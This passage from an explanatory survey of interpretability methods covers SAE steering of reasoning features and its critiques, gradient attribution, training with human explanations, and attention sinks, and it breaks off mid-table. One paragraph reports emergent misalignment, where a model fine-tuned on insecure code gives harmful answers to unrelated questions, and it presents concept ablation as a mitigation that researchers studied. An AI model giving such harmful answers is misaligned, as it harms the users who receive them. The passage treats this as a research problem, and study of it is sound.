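A sample in which half the answers are wrong gives a change plenty of errors to correct. In normal use, a good model makes fewer errors and has more correct answers to lose. If the model's accuracy is a, and the change corrects a share f of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·b.

In the balanced sample, a is 0.5. The score of 271 fixes only the difference between f and b, so many splits are possible. The three in this table are hypothetical:

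| Wrong answers corrected (of 1,000) | Right answers broken (of 1,000) | Change at 50% accuracy | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271 | 0 | +13.6 | +8.1 | +2.7 |
| 300 | 29 | +13.6 | +7.0 | +0.4 |
| 350 | 79 | +13.6 | +5.0 | −3.6 |

A model that is right 90% of the time would gain at most 2.7 points, and could easily lose accuracy. On a task the model usually gets wrong, the gain could exceed 13.6 points. With the middle split and 30% accuracy, it would be about 20 points.

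Engineers could improve accuracy more reliably by switching off the heads only when the classifier predicts an error. Suppose it correctly classifies 70% of the wrong predictions and 70% of the right ones, and that switching off the heads corrects the same share of wrong predictions and breaks the same share of right ones, whether or not they are flagged. At 90% accuracy, the middle split would then gain 1.3 points instead of 0.4, and the last split would gain 0.3 points instead of losing 3.6. Engineers would have to run the model a second time for every flagged prediction.

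### Steering "reasoning" features

Galichin and colleagues worked with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such models use certain words much more often than ordinary written solutions do. The researchers chose ten of these: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

They then looked for SAE features that are active near these words, using a measure called ReasonScore:

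ReasonScore = p·H^0.7 − q

Here p is the feature's share of all SAE activation near the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and q is its share everywhere else. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. A feature with p = 2%, q = 0.5% and H = 1 scores 0.015. If the same feature responded only to "wait", H would be 0 and the score would be negative.

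A person read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The researchers steered the model with each of the 46 and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that they had also used to choose the steering strength. Only nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point. Another 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by as much as 4 points.

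The researchers tested the nine best features, plus one that shortened the model's answers, on MATH-500 again, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The table shows results for four of the seven features the paper reports, with the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
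| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The gains of 13.4, 2.2 and 4 points in the paper's summary come from different features. The summary pairs them with longer reasoning, but feature 61104, which produced the 13.4-point gain on AIME, made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three tests. If its gains are real, the model would be more accurate with less computation, which is a better result than the summary suggests.

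The gains are small compared with the noise. On AIME, the 13.4-point gain is four more problems out of 30, and the standard error of the unsteered score is about 9 points. On GPQA Diamond, the best gain is eight questions, or about 4 points, and the standard error is 3.6 points. MATH-500 has more questions, but the researchers had used it to choose both the features and the steering strength, so the gain there is partly due to that selection.

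Six of the seven features raised the score on all three tests, but these gains are not independent evidence, because the paper compares them all with the same unsteered scores. If those scores happened to be low, every feature would look good. The paper also gives identical unsteered scores on every test under two labels, majority vote over four answers and accuracy of single answers. Majority voting usually raises accuracy, so one of the labels is probably wrong. If the unsteered model answered only once per question, some of the apparent gain could come from voting rather than steering.

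The description of the SAE is also uncertain. The conference version, *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), describes an SAE that captures 84.2% of the variance in the activations, while the 2025 version gives 68.5%. Yet both report the same scores for the same feature numbers.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the ten words matter. When the researchers prevented the model from writing them, its single-answer accuracy fell from 53.3% to 20.0% on AIME, from 93.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500 and from 50.0% to 41.9% on GPQA Diamond. When they banned ten random words instead, accuracy on the three tests was 48.6%, 89.4% and 48.5%, averaged over ten different sets of words. This is a good control, but it tests words rather than features. For steering, Galichin and colleagues compare the scores only with those of the unsteered model, not with the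 results of steering in random directions. They also call the effect of the random bans statistically insignificant, although accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 3.8 points. By that standard, the 2.2-point rise from steering on the same test is hardly significant either.

The features seem to be connected with reasoning training. An SAE trained on the base model, before it learned to reason at length, contained none of the 46 features, and only 4% of them appeared after the researchers trained the SAE further on reasoning text. When they used both the reasoning model and reasoning text, between 51% and 60% appeared. This is evidence that the reasoning model has these features, but not that strengthening them improves its answers.

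### Do the features detect reasoning or words?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what such features respond to. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text.

For each feature, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average activation on them, and also ranked sequences of two and three tokens. Then they inserted a few of the highest-ranked ones into 64-token pieces of web text. They might, for example, put "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps" into a passage about gardening. A feature that detects reasoning should stay inactive, because the passage still contains no reasoning.

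Ma and colleagues measured the effect with Cohen's d, which is the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation of the activations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features showed at least a small effect. They also tested the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. In that SAE, 77% of the features showed at least a small effect with one reasoning dataset and 59% with the other. The effect was large for 46% and 25% of the features, respectively.

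These shares are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by its strongest effect. The same kind of selection inflates benchmark gains. The researchers also chose their 100 features using a measure other than ReasonScore, so the test may not include all 46 features that Galichin and colleagues kept.

In each combination, the researchers took up to 20 features that did not respond to inserted words and used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. It wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the feature became inactive. None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is demanding, because the search could run for up to ten rounds and stopped early after finding only three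 counterexamples of each kind. Without a feature known to represent reasoning, it is hard to tell whether any feature could pass.

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might represent words better than other parts of reasoning. SAE training penalises the total size of the active features. In their simplified model, this penalty shrinks every component of an activation by a fixed amount t and removes components smaller than t. Suppose that reasoning text produces one component of size 1 for the word "wait" and 100 components with a typical size of 0.1 for everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text. The two parts have the same energy (sum of squares). With t = 0.2, the "wait" component shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its energy, while the other 100 components keep about 1% of theirs. The SAE would then represent the word well and lose most of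 the rest. Real SAEs are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues present the calculation as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

The same paper includes a small steering experiment with three features of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Without steering, the model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA Diamond. When steered with each feature in turn, it scored 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% on AIME, and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% on GPQA Diamond. The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is far beyond noise, although the paper's abstract calls the changes minimal. A score of 13.6% is also well below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

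Ma and colleagues used a different model, SAE and features from Galichin and colleagues, and did not tune their steering strength of 2 for Gemma, so their result does not refute the gains that Galichin and colleagues report. The conference version of Galichin and colleagues' paper dates from about the same time as the criticism and does not discuss it. The steering gains still have neither a direct replication nor a direct refutation.

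### Changing a habit or improving an answer

Steering has a better record as a way to control behaviour. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which SAE features influenced whether a model refuses a request, how it follows instructions, and whether it declines to answer questions about an unfamiliar subject or invents details. A feature does not have to represent anything deep to be useful in these ways. For example, a feature that detects the phrases of a refusal is useful if steering with it makes the model refuse less often.

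Accuracy is harder to improve by steering, because steering adds the same vector for every question and different questions need different answers. The vector is unlikely to supply the missing step in a particular proof. It can change a general tendency, such as how long the model reasons or how readily it checks its work, which may raise accuracy if that tendency was poorly adjusted.

Ma and colleagues point to earlier work in which simple changes to the wording and length of a model's reasoning substantially raised scores on reasoning benchmarks. A fair test of a "reflection" feature would compare it with an instruction to double-check the answer, or with inserting the word "wait", at the same average length of reasoning. If those methods did as well, the SAE would have added nothing to accuracy, although it might still have helped researchers understand where the gain came from.

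### Why finding a feature does not show what changing it does

In both the code-model study and the reasoning study, researchers chose what to change by looking for activations that correlate with an outcome. Even a perfect correlation can give no information about the effect of a change. Suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal in ordinary text, and the model computes its answer only from the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the answer perfectly, which suggests that raising this number by 1 will raise the answer by 1. But if researchers raise only the first number, the answer stays the same. Testing the probe on more ordinary text wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two numbers would still be equal.

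Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give this example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* and prove a general version of it. Ordinary prompts show how the model responds to changes in its activations only along the directions in which they naturally vary. If an edit moves the activations in any other direction, the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

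For a model whose parameters are available, gradients supply the missing information. Let F be the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, H its activations, and Δ the edit that researchers plan to make. The predicted effect is

attribution = average over prompts of Δ(H)·∇F(H),

where ∇F measures how strongly F responds to a small change in each activation. For example, if F rises by 0.02 for each unit of a feature and the edit removes 5 units, the predicted change is −0.1. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt, after which researchers can estimate the effects of many different edits without carrying them out.

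A feature can be strongly associated with a task yet have little effect on the model's output, as in one case from Google's Gemma-2-9B. Given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". A method that finds relevant features using only associations selected 39 for this type of task. Removing the feature it ranked first barely changed the probability. Removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though this was a much smaller edit. The gradients predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

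The main experiments cover four models and eleven tasks, including recalling capital cities and simple arithmetic, with features chosen on 7,063 prompts and effects measured on 1,755 others. The gradients correctly predicted whether removing a single feature would raise or lower the log-probability in 91% to 97% of the cases where removal had any effect, depending on the model. Predictions from a linear probe were correct in only 17% to 35%.

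The probe is right less than half the time, which is worse than a coin flip, mostly for a technical reason. It reads only the last position of the prompt, so it predicts no effect for a feature that is active only earlier, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The comparison with a coin flip is fair to someone who needs a prediction, but the low score does not mean that reversing the probe's predictions would make them reliable.

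The probe also greatly overestimates the size of effects. For steering at the last position, the typical effect predicted from the gradients was 3% to 5% of the effect implied by the probe, and the effects measured in small steering experiments matched the gradient predictions almost exactly.

Gradients predict an edit's effect less reliably as the edit grows. When Guo and colleagues steered by the largest activation they had observed for a feature, gradients predicted the direction of nearly every effect. At five times that strength, most of the predictions were off by more than half the size of the actual effect. Galichin and colleagues steered at twice the largest activation, between these two strengths, so gradients might give a rough guide there but could not replace the experiment.

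Attribution also helps with choosing features. In 28 comparisons at the strength of the largest activation, attribution identified the candidate with the greatest steering effect 16 times, the association-based method that had supplied the candidates three times, and the probe once. Sets of features chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by probes. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the association-based method in three of the four models, but smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B.

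"Larger" here means larger in absolute value, so the chosen features include some whose removal makes the correct answer less likely. To improve a model, researchers would have to keep only the edits with a positive predicted effect and then count correct answers on new prompts. Raising the probability of the correct answer doesn't always change what the model writes. If "Turkish" rises from 0.349 to 0.403 but another word has a probability of 0.45, a model that always writes the most likely word still gets the question wrong.

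## Training a model with human explanations

The methods covered so far start from something a trained model already does. People can also start from the task, by judging which parts of an input should matter and training a model to rely on them. They may mark those parts in a photograph or sentence, or decide that a feature inside the model is irrelevant.

Training a model with human explanations is mainly meant to remove shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a medical model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk in patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma did do better in the hospital records, because they received better care. More such records would have confirmed the rule, but a doctor could tell that it was dangerous.

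### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues put a person's judgement into the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a single example, their loss is

loss = −log p(correct class) + λ₁ · Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂S/∂xⱼ)² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual one and rewards correct answers. In the second, Aⱼ is 1 if a person has marked input j as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and S is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the classes. The gradient ∂S/∂xⱼ measures how strongly the model's output responds to input j. If the gradient is 0.01 for a marked pixel and λ₁ is 1,000, that pixel adds 0.1 to the loss. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, a common precaution against memorisation.

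The penalty makes gradients small in irrelevant parts of the input and does not constrain them elsewhere. Requiring large gradients in relevant parts would be a mistake, because small changes anywhere in the input should hardly affect a confident prediction. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) presents the same penalty as a form of user feedback in which a person marks what is wrong with the model's explanation.

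To test the penalty, Ross and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and put a small grey square in one corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 3 had a shade of 180. In the test images, the shade was random. Without the squares, their network classified 96% of test digits correctly. With them, its accuracy was 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its normal level.

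The recovery doesn't prove that the marks were responsible, because penalising all gradients, without human marks, can also improve accuracy on new data. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. The researchers made images of 5 by 5 pixels that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but when the researchers penalised gradients at the corners, they learned the top-row rule instead. A general smoothing effect would not explain why the choice of rule depends on where the marks are.

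Human marks were not strictly necessary for the digits, however. In another version of the method, a program marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and a new network is trained to avoid relying on them. One round restored normal accuracy, but by the last round the network was using the grey squares again in some cases. A person still has to recognise which of the resulting networks is the good one.

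### Teaching a model where to look

Most of the debate about human explanations concerns visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it. These models often ignore the image. They may answer "yellow" when asked what colour the bananas are, even if the bananas shown are green. Researchers call an answer visually grounded if the model bases it on the relevant part of the image.

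The VQA-CP dataset rearranges an existing dataset, VQA, so that the common answers differ between training and test. This penalises guessing from the question alone. For example, the usual answer to "What sport is this?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used records of where people look. In an earlier study, people had seen a blurred image and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. HINT scores each region of the image by comparing the average human attention inside the region with the average outside:

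human importance = inside/(inside + outside).

HINT also computes the model's sensitivity to each region, which is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the numbers that represent the region. The human scores and the model's sensitivities are not on comparable scales, so HINT compares only their rankings. For every pair of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order to people, it adds the difference between the two sensitivities to the loss. Suppose that people rank the bananas above the market stall, but the model's sensitivity is 0.2 for the bananas and 0.7 for the stall. This pair adds 0.5 to the loss. HINT also keeps the ordinary loss so that the model still learns to answer correctly.

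Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the model's attention weights to match the human records, but this did not reduce its reliance on the question. A model can attend to the relevant part of an image and then ignore it in later layers. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 7 points to 46.73%, using human records for only about 6% of the training data.

Wu and Mooney published a similar method, SCR, in the same year. It penalises the model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one, or if the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the correct one. It worked best when the important regions were derived from written explanations.

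### Random cues work just as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether these gains came from the human records. They trained HINT and SCR with the proper cues, with inverted cues that directed the model to whatever people had ignored, and with random numbers. They also tested each method on VQAv2, where training and test answers have similar distributions. The percentages are averages over five runs.

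| Method and cues | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Regulariser, no cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

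The test score on VQA-CPv2 rises by 8 or 9 points whichever cues the model is trained with. The gain is the same even when random cues change on every pass through the data, so it does not depend on the model using the same regions consistently.

The regulariser in the last row uses no information about images. It adds a term to the ordinary loss that pushes the model's score for every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training examples was enough to match the human cues.

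HINT's gain came mostly from yes/no questions. The baseline scored 41.1% on these, which is worse than guessing, while HINT scored 65.2% with human cues and 66.9% with random ones. On counting questions and the remaining, more open questions, HINT's scores changed by less than 2 points. The baseline did badly on yes/no questions because "no" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so a model with a learned bias toward "no" is usually wrong. Anything that weakens this bias will therefore raise the total score, and all these methods disturb the model enough to weaken it.

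Shrestha and colleagues also compared individual answers. A model with human cues and a model with inverted or random cues were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the questions. The figure was 84% to 86% for a model with human cues and the baseline, and it would be about 50% for two unrelated models with 48% accuracy. Tests for differences between the sets of cues gave p-values of 0.3 or more. A high p-value does not prove that two methods are equal, but the overall differences are at most 0.2 points.

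Human and random cues led to equal total scores, but the results differed by question type. On open questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, while on yes/no questions it scored 4.4 points higher with random cues. The human cues may therefore have helped a little on open questions, where the preference for "no" has no effect. But the gain over the baseline there was only 0.8 points, much less than the 9 points that SCR seemed to add.

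Human cues also made the models slightly better grounded but did not improve the total score. Even so, for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones.

### Why removing a shortcut can lower accuracy

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a model that really used the image should improve everywhere, but accuracy fell on the training data and on VQAv2. This argument is weaker than the one from random cues, because a model that stops relying on a shortcut can also lose accuracy.

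Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and the rest green, and a model can tell the colour from the picture 80% of the time. If a banana looks green, the odds of yellow to green are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.18 to 0.08. "Yellow" is still the better guess, so the model is most accurate if it ignores the picture and always answers "yellow".

| Share of yellow bananas | Always "yellow" | Trusting the picture |
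|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

A model that starts to rely on the picture loses 10 points of accuracy on familiar data but gains 70 when most bananas are green. It would improve on both only if its accuracy at recognising colours also rose above 90%. A fall in familiar accuracy is therefore consistent with either real grounding or mere regularisation, and only comparing the results with those from inverted and random cues can distinguish the two. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell when the researchers trained further on only the examples that have cues, but rose slightly when they used the whole training set.

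The same trade-off makes it hard to choose a penalty's strength. If the validation data also contain the shortcut, the setting with the best validation accuracy will tend to leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing the strength, λ₁, until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equally large. In their experiments, test accuracy was highest in that region, and setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference.

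### Better methods and better tests

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted the criticism of HINT and SCR and designed *VisFIS*, a method that uses the human marks in four ways. For the question about bananas, the model should answer correctly when it sees only the bananas, have low confidence when it sees everything except the bananas, give the other regions no importance, and rank all regions roughly as people do. They also ran the control that Shrestha and colleagues had proposed. The table gives accuracy on test data with shifted answer distributions. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes whose relevant regions are known exactly.

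| Method | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random regions, no human marks | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, human marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

This time the content of the marks clearly matters. Neither HINT nor SCR significantly outperforms the best method without human marks on any of the three datasets. VisFIS also raised accuracy on familiar data by 1.2 to 3.0 points, so it passes the stricter test of improving on both kinds of data.

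The random marks, however, lower accuracy below the baseline, probably because they train the model to be unsure when the evidence is visible. The 10.5-point gap between human and random marks on CLEVR-XAI therefore overstates how much the human marks contribute. The second row of the table is a better reference because it applies a similar exercise without this harmful signal, and human marks improve accuracy by 4.7 points over it.

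How the marks help is less clear. The model does not seem to have simply learned to look where people look, because the rank correlation between its explanations and the human marks was 0.23 for VisFIS, compared with 0.29 for the baseline. Ying and colleagues argue that agreement matters only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model relied on. Among faithful explanations, the model's answer was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed closely with the human marks, and roughly 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. For unfaithful explanations, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy.

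They also measured whether models were "right for the right reasons", for instance by showing them only the relevant regions. These measures did not help predict which models would do well on shifted data. Accuracy on familiar data alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data, and the correlation was 0.852 when the measures were added.

The early results may also have been weak because the cues were wrong. Many of these models receive only a list of objects that a separate detector found in the image. If the detector has labelled a cow as a horse, training the model to rely on that object teaches it something false. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of their GQA training questions came with all the relevant information. Marks based on location alone also selected an average of 5.4 objects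 per question, of which only 2.6 were relevant.

They corrected the object lists in the training data and trained models with and without each method. On shifted test data, the corrections raised the gain from VisFIS from 0.9 to 3.3 points and turned HINT's loss of 1.4 points into a gain of 1.1. The main comparisons include marks of different quality, but no random marks. On test questions with complete information, VisFIS gained 3.9 points with marks based on location alone and 6.3 points when the marks also had to fit the content. If the gain came only from regularisation, it would not obviously depend on how accurate the marks were. The corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose questions call for more common sense and whose images have sparser labels.

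The usual tests may also fail to detect better grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), a standard model answered 44.6% of the questions in a shifted version of GQA correctly, but two thirds of those correct answers did not depend on the relevant objects. Training a model to use those objects therefore need not raise its score. Reich and Schultz built a test in which they changed the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, and kept the question the same. The same model scored 16.3% on this test. After training with corrected object lists, it scored 64.4%, while its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed (40.1% and 41.7%). The gain came from better training inputs, and the training did not penalize the model's explanations.

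In text classification, people mark words instead of regions, and researchers call the marked words a rationale. Ying and colleagues cite several studies in which supervision with rationales improved accuracy, and another that penalised a hate-speech detector for giving importance to the names of social groups. It is often harder to say which words should count. Ross and colleagues trained a network to distinguish posts from discussion groups on atheism and Christianity. It sensibly associated "church" with Christianity, but it also associated "edu" with atheism because of an accident of the data. It associated "freedom" with atheism too, and people could disagree about whether it should. When the researchers repeatedly forced the network to rely on different words, training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy became unstable.

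### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Annotating inputs takes effort because a person has to go through many examples. A person can instead judge the features inside the model once, and those judgments apply to all examples. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) call their version of this method SHIFT.

Researchers trained a classifier to recognise a person's profession from text, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, as if every professor were a man and every nurse a woman. They split the model's activations into SAE features and estimated each feature's influence on the classifier by averaging gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero, which is more accurate for large edits than using a single gradient. A person then looked at what activates each influential feature and removed the irrelevant ones.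 *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* gives the example of features that detect feminine pronouns.

The researchers tested the classifier on balanced data, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often its output matched the person's gender, which would be 50% if gender played no role.

| Version | Correct profession | Matches gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
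|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neurons removed instead | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ideal reference | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gains are large, and the classifier came close to the reference without any balanced training data. The comparison has no control that removes the same number of random features, but the middle column partly makes up for this. A random disturbance might weaken the classifier's reliance on gender, much as it weakened the preference for "no" in VQA-CP, but it would probably also damage the recognition of professions. Here, accuracy on gender fell almost to chance while accuracy on professions rose by 27 points. The language model was Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, so the result provides little evidence about large models.

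SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove unwanted directions while a language model is still learning a new task. If d is such a direction, with length 1, they replace each activation x with

x′ = x − (x·d)·d,

which leaves no component along d. For x = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Since the model cannot use the direction during training, it has to solve the task in some other way.

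They applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut the number of these answers to a tenth without lowering performance on the task itself. This is consistent with the banana example. Removing a shortcut lowers accuracy on familiar data only if the shortcut helps predict the answer there, and a general tendency to give harmful answers presumably doesn't help a model write code.

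An earlier version, *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, compares the method with removing random features, a control that SHIFT lacks. It uses a gender task and a task in which the model sees more than one multiple-choice question and must learn which one to answer. Removing the chosen features led to the intended behaviour in 13 of 17 cases, significantly more often than removing random ones. Another version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, 2025), reports complete success on the gender task but success in only 10 of 16 multiple-choice scenarios. The method is therefore not reliable on every task, but it did better than random removal, so its successes are unlikely to be a side effect of disturbing the model.

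### Can people find the wrong pattern?

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew what the shortcut was. Ross and colleagues had drawn the grey squares, and Marks and colleagues had chosen data in which gender predicted profession. SHIFT does not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but a person inspecting features in this setting would naturally look for gender. Finding an unknown shortcut in a large model is harder, so success with a planted one is only weak evidence that people could do it.

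An explanation may not show the problem. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues combined measurements of tumours with measurements of iris flowers, arranged so that both predicted the label. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network was relying on them. Yet LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by varying the input and fitting a simple model to the results, identified only one measurement as important, and it came from the tumours. A doctor who saw that explanation would have had no reason to object. Gradients did show that the network was using the flower measurements.

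SAE features may be better suited to removing shortcuts than to improving a model's reasoning. Crowdworkers rated them much easier to interpret than single neurons. Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning features respond mainly to particular words. That is a weakness if the aim is to strengthen reasoning, but a feature that detects the word "she" may be exactly what a person needs to remove a gender shortcut. However, the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut could survive in the part that nobody can inspect.

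People can also trust a model too readily. In a study by Selvaraju and colleagues, participants found models trained with HINT more reasonable and trustworthy than ordinary ones. But Shrestha and colleagues later found that models of this kind were no more accurate than models trained on random cues. They also warn against judging a model from selected images. They found images where a model relied on the right region and answered correctly, but also images where it answered correctly without relying on the relevant region. For example, when asked what a swimmer was doing, the models trained on inverted and random cues correctly answered "surfing", although the regions that influenced them most did not include the swimmer.

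## Architecture changes that began with an observed pattern

When people mark words or remove features, they correct one model on one task. An observed pattern can also lead researchers to change the architecture, which affects every later model built to that design. Three well-known cases involve attention sinks in language models, high-norm tokens in image models, and induction heads. In each case the new design had the intended effect, but there is weaker evidence that it worked for the reason its designers gave.

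### Attention sinks

A language model in a very long conversation can't keep every earlier token in memory. An obvious remedy is to keep only the most recent ones. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this with Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 5 equally likely tokens.

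| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Xiao and colleagues found that a language model failed once the first few tokens of a book were no longer in its memory. In a smaller version of the model, they saw that heads above the lowest two layers put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it was. They called such tokens attention sinks. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so their position matters much more than their meaning.

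Xiao and colleagues trace the sinks to softmax. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. The spare weight tends to go to the first token because every later token can attend to it. Suppose the first token gets 80% of a head's attention and contributes almost nothing to its output. If that token drops out of memory, softmax multiplies all the other weights by five, and a head that had little effect now has a strong one.

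The remedy, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens. With it, models processed texts of 4 million tokens, up to 22 times faster than with the only other method that worked. Nvidia and Hugging Face have since built it into their software. StreamingLLM restores lost accuracy but does not raise it above the model's normal level. On a continuous stream of easy science questions, the 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 71.3% with StreamingLLM, the same as when it answered the questions one at a time. It scored 3.6% when it kept only recent tokens.

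Xiao and colleagues also trained small, 160-million-parameter models to test a design change. They trained one with an extra token at the start of every text to serve as the sink. For its best perplexity, this model needed only that token and the recent ones, whereas the ordinary model needed at least two initial tokens. Its accuracy on standard benchmarks was about the same as the ordinary model's.

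Another of these models tested the explanation more directly. Its softmax had an extra 1 in the denominator,

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ)/(1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)),

where the s values are the raw attention scores. The weights can now add up to less than 1, so the heads no longer need a sink. If the softmax constraint were the whole explanation, this model should have worked without the initial tokens. It still needed them. Its perplexity was 19.90 with one initial token and 18.01 with four. On the other hand, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reports a small model with no sinks at all after replacing softmax with ReLU, a function that can give every token a weight of zero. The constraint is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it.

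### Gated attention

A gate gives a head a direct way to contribute nothing. It multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

gated output = σ(x·W) × attention output.

Here x is the token's vector, W contains learned parameters, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.1, a tenth of the head's output reaches the next step, whichever tokens the head attended to.

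*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares more than 30 designs. The main comparison uses models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.026 | 58.8 | 46.7% |
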